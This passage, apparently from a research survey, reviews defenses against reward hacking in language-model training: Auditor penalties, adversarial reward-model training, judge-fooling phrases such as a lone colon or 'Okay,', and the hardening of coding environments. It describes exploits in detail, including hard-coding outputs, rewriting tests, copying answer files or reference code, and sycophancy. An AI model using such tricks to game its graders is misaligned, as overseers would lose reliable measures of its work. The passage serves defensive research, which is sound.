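where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine and γ sets the severity. Among responses with similarly high scores, the Auditor gave genuine ones an average of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. At γ = 2, a response with a score of 4 and A = 0.89 keeps 3.2 points, and one with A = 0.21 keeps 0.2. (The formula needs positive scores, since shrinking a negative score toward zero would reward an exploit.)

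Beigi and colleagues compared this method with several others on three kinds of hacking: agreeing with users who are wrong (sycophancy), writing overly long summaries, and gaming coding tasks by hard-coding expected outputs or changing assertions. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column gives the share of coding problems solved on held-out tests.

| Training method | Sycophancy | Summary length (tokens) | Code gaming | Problems solved |
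|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| No defense | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Reward-model ensemble (mean) | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Adv-RM did somewhat better than the KL penalty and the ensemble, but most of the code gaming remained. Beigi and colleagues attribute the remaining gaming to biases that both of Adv-RM's reward models learned from the same data. Retraining on the Hacker's responses helped more, and the Auditor helped most. However, the comparison comes from the Auditor's own developers, and the ensemble only averaged its models' scores, without penalizing disagreement.

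They also report that hacking spreads between tasks. Training a Hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training one only on sycophancy raised its rate of code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. UK AISI got less consistent results with open models, so the effect may not be general.

The defense generalized less well across tasks than the attack did. Auditors trained on sycophancy detected length exploits fairly well, and vice versa, but detection was close to chance when Auditors were trained on one of these tasks and tested on code, or the reverse. An Auditor trained on sycophancy lowered code gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on code lowered it to 19.6%. Developers would therefore need examples of each kind of exploit they want to prevent.

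A learned reward model scored all three tasks, including the coding one. The experiment therefore shows that an Auditor can limit the rewards such a model gives to code that games its tests. It does not show that an Auditor would work on a flawed test harness, which has no internal activations to read.

### Small edits and inserted sentences

Developers can also generate attacks without training an attacker. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, altered the responses in a reward model's training data and penalized the model whenever the altered version scored higher than the original. The alterations included typos, swapped words, token swaps chosen using the model's gradients, and inserted sentences that were unrelated to the text. They also perturbed the model's internal representation of each token.

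They then attacked the reward model on 100 prompts. Editing attacks could run for up to 512 rounds and succeeded if a rejected response came to outscore the preferred one. An inserted sentence succeeded if it raised the preferred response's score.

| Attack | Success with ordinary training | Success with combined adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and word changes | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 95.3% | 64.7% |
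| Plausible substitutions suggested by a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserted unrelated sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% |

The combined training made attacks harder without preventing them. The plausible substitutions still nearly always worked, but even they took an average of 83 rounds instead of 49. Tamber and colleagues warn that a test with fewer rounds would have made the model look more robust than it was.

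Training against one family of attacks often did little to protect against another. Training on typos reduced the success rate of inserted sentences only from 2.33% to 1.79%. Training on inserted sentences nearly eliminated that attack, but gradient-guided swaps still succeeded 92% of the time. The researchers therefore combined several kinds of training.

To see whether this robustness helps in reinforcement learning, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ordinary and adversarially trained reward models at two KL penalty strengths (β). A language-model judge compared the resulting policies on 1,774 prompts. At β = 0.01, the policy trained with the medium-strength adversarial reward model won 46.3% of comparisons against the policy trained with the ordinary reward model and lost 42.6%. At β = 0.02, it won 46.1% and lost 39.9%. Policies trained with the more robust reward models also tended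 to stay closer to the reference policy.

These gains are small, but they suggest that adversarial training and a KL penalty can complement each other. Doubling β reduced the ordinary policy's average advantage over the untrained model from 0.29 to 0.21 on the judge's scale. With the adversarially trained reward model, the advantage fell only from 0.34 to 0.32.

### Phrases that work like bugs

Fixed phrases such as a lone colon or "Thought Process:" fool some learned judges on many different questions, which makes them closely resemble code bugs. Zhao and colleagues (2025) documented these phrases in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* and retrained a judge on truncated responses labeled incorrect. Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered acceptance of the known phrases to 0.1%, though only in tests on fixed responses.

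Zhao and colleagues started from ten phrases chosen by hand. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) automated the search in *AdvJudge-Zero*, looking for short, ordinary text that a policy could plausibly write during training. They tested six general-purpose judges on four sets of questions. In 22 of the 24 combinations of judge and question set, the judge accepted at least one of the phrases they found, submitted as the whole response, as a correct answer to more than 90% of the questions.

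That is a worst case. When the phrases were instead added to the end of a complete wrong solution, their average success rate was 27.5% against Llama-3.2-3B, at most 23% against the Qwen and Gemma judges, and 58.1% against Omni-Judge, a specialized math judge.

The search also found phrases that worked on the judge that Zhao and colleagues had retrained. The retrained judge accepted almost none of the ten known phrases, but at least one new phrase worked 9.6% of the time on one set of questions.

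Developers can block some of these phrases with ordinary code. Filtering out special symbols, role markers and similar artifacts cut the success rate against Omni-Judge from 30.4% to 1.4%. The same filter lowered the rate against Qwen3-30B only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because everyday text also worked against that judge. The word "Okay," made it accept between half and 87% of wrong responses, depending on the question set.

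Li and colleagues fine-tuned each such judge on 10,000 examples, half of them correct answers and half wrong answers or phrases from the search. The mix of phrases mattered more than the number. For Omni-Judge, a random sample of phrases gave no protection against phrases found on other families of models, which still worked 32.3% of the time. A sample balanced across nine types of phrase cut this to 10.0%.

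Gupta and Joshi then used Qwen3-30B as the judge in reinforcement learning, with ten runs on each of two sets of math problems, MATH and GSM8K. False positives came to dominate in five MATH runs and three GSM8K runs with the original judge, but in none of the 20 runs with the retrained one. The average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42.

According to the survey, 88% of the false positives on MATH were empty responses. A simple check for these would have blocked most of the false positives without retraining, although the policy might then have found another exploit.

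Gupta and Joshi report that a new search still found phrases that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. The policies in these runs presumably never wrote such phrases often enough for training to reinforce them, but a different policy might.

### Which exploits to fix first

An exploit's danger depends on how often the policy produces it and how often the judge accepts it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) combines these two rates into a measure called exposure, which it uses to rank exploits before training. Suppose one pattern appears in 4% of responses and the judge accepts it half the time, while another appears in 0.1% and the judge nearly always accepts it. If exposure is the product of the two rates, it is 2% for the first pattern and about 0.1% for the second, so the first is more urgent even though the judge accepts it less reliably.

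In all 12 main runs where a policy began exploiting the judge, it started with the pattern that had the highest exposure. Ranking patterns only by how often the judge accepted them correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in six of those runs. Blocking the pattern that the judge accepted most often did not change which one the policy exploited. Blocking the pattern with the highest exposure delayed exploitation, but the policy then exploited another pattern.

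A low-exposure pattern can still become dominant later if the judge accepts it more reliably and the policy keeps producing it, so developers who use this ranking would have to remeasure exposure as the policy changes.

### Attacking and repairing coding environments

When the scorer is a program, the counterpart of adversarial training is to look for exploits in the environment and fix them. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks with shortcuts available. One task asked for certain entries from a 50-megabyte log, and OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them. When Thaman blocked access to that file's directory, o3 solved the task honestly.

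Across the benchmark, simple hardening of this kind cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, from 6.5% to 0.8% in Gupta and Joshi's summary, without lowering task success. But Thaman tested finished models and did not train any in the hardened environments. Reinforcement learning would give a policy many more chances to find exploits that the hardening missed.

Weak tests are harder to repair than an exposed answer file. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked language models to write faulty fixes that would still pass the tests for 49 real software bugs. Rajan ran each passing fix and compared its behavior with the correct fix's. This comparison was necessary because an attacker that had not seen the correct fix wrote it by accident in 31% of its passing attempts.

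With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks accepted a fix that behaved differently from the correct one. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average was 57.8%. Some of these differences may be harmless. If we count only differences on inputs that the bug report describes, the rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8%. Either way, an audit with a weak attacker can make an environment look much safer than it is.

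Rajan then had a language model write extra tests to block the faulty fixes. Of these tests, 61.9% also rejected the correct fix, so using them would have penalized honest solutions. The repair process discarded those tests, and a language-model judge decided whether the remaining ones blocked the exploit.

Gupta and Joshi cite this process as having repaired 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60, but the November 2026 version of Rajan's study no longer supports that success rate. Rajan ran the tests instead of relying on the learned judge and found that the code repairs had worked on only one of the seven exploitable tasks that the judge had counted as repaired.

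Repairing the tests worked much better once Rajan ran each new test and accepted only those that passed on the correct fix and failed on the faulty one. He produced such tests for 290 of 324 faulty fixes in a dataset used to train an open coding agent. All of those fixes had passed the original tests. One fix checked for the random seeds used in a test and returned answers from a prepared table.

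### Repairs that block honest work

A patch can also be so broad that it blocks legitimate solutions. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a process in which one agent looks for exploits and another patches the checker. One patch disabled a Python module that some legitimate solutions needed. The fixing agent found the problem when it tested a legitimate solution, and it narrowed the patch, but the next iterations copied the broad version back from other tasks.

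The defenses blocked some honest solutions. The researchers fixed this by showing the agent which ones had failed and asking it to relax its defenses. Attacks based on known exploits still never succeeded after the change. In another set of tasks, a third agent attempted honest solutions throughout, which caught excessive restrictions early.

Rejecting honest solutions also means the model is rewarded less often for solving tasks honestly, which led to earlier hacking in Wong and colleagues' experiments. A patch that blocks one exploit but also rejects many honest solutions could therefore make the model more likely to use the remaining exploits.

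### Exploits that appear only during training

Audits before training do not find every problem. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers audited their environments in advance but still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the training run. One public environment revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the correct fix in the project's version history. Other problems, such as tasks with empty instructions, were unrelated to hacking.

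In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found similar leaks while training 27-billion-parameter models on coding, terminal and office tasks. In one early run, the model copied existing reference code in 12.33% of its attempts at CodeWorld, a set of tasks that require adding new software features, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. The model had found the code in build folders, installed packages and other copies of the project.

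Zhang and colleagues removed the copies of the reference code and the version history that revealed fixes. They also isolated the test files and restored protected copies of them, so that a model's changes to the tests could not affect its score. Protecting the tests addresses a separate exploit, since removing reference code does not stop a submission from rewriting its tests.

Repairing many tasks by hand takes a lot of work and can still leave gaps. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks, which took engineers 404 hours. When he attacked 100 tasks from the repaired version once each, 23 still accepted a faulty fix.

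### What a repair guarantees

Some code repairs remove an exploit completely. Deleting the answer file stops any policy from copying it, and moving the grader out of a submission's reach prevents every attempt to overwrite it, including ones developers have not thought of. Developers can check such a repair by running the exploit again.

Retraining a judge gives no comparable guarantee. It changes which responses the judge accepts, but developers can test the retrained judge only on the examples they have. Even the kinds of phrases used for retraining still succeeded against Qwen3-30B 3.7% of the time afterward, down from 99.4%. An update that corrects how the judge handles one phrase could also introduce an error elsewhere.

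How complete a repair is depends partly on whether it removes the means of cheating or only covers one more example of it. Deleting an answer file removes the means. Adding a test to a harness is closer to retraining a judge. The test permanently blocks the faulty program it was written for, and others that fail in the same way, but a slightly different faulty program may still pass.

An incomplete repair can be enough if the remaining exploits are too rare for the policy to find, as the 20 runs with the retrained judge suggest. The same repair may fail with a more capable policy or a longer run. In the experiment with three test-harness loopholes, closing two led the policy to exploit the third.

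Developers can also apply a code rule before a learned judge grades an attempt. Zhang and colleagues used a language-model grader for office tasks that was too lenient toward invalid commands. It gave full marks to one attempt in which the system had rejected 90 commands. Two training steps later, invalid commands affected every attempt in the training batch, and the reward then collapsed.

They went back to an earlier checkpoint and deducted 0.1 points for each invalid command, but the problem returned by step 146. They went back again and shortened the attempts, but the problem returned by step 187. Finally, they added a rule that ended an attempt with zero reward at its first invalid command. With that rule and the earlier changes in place, training stayed stable until step 270.
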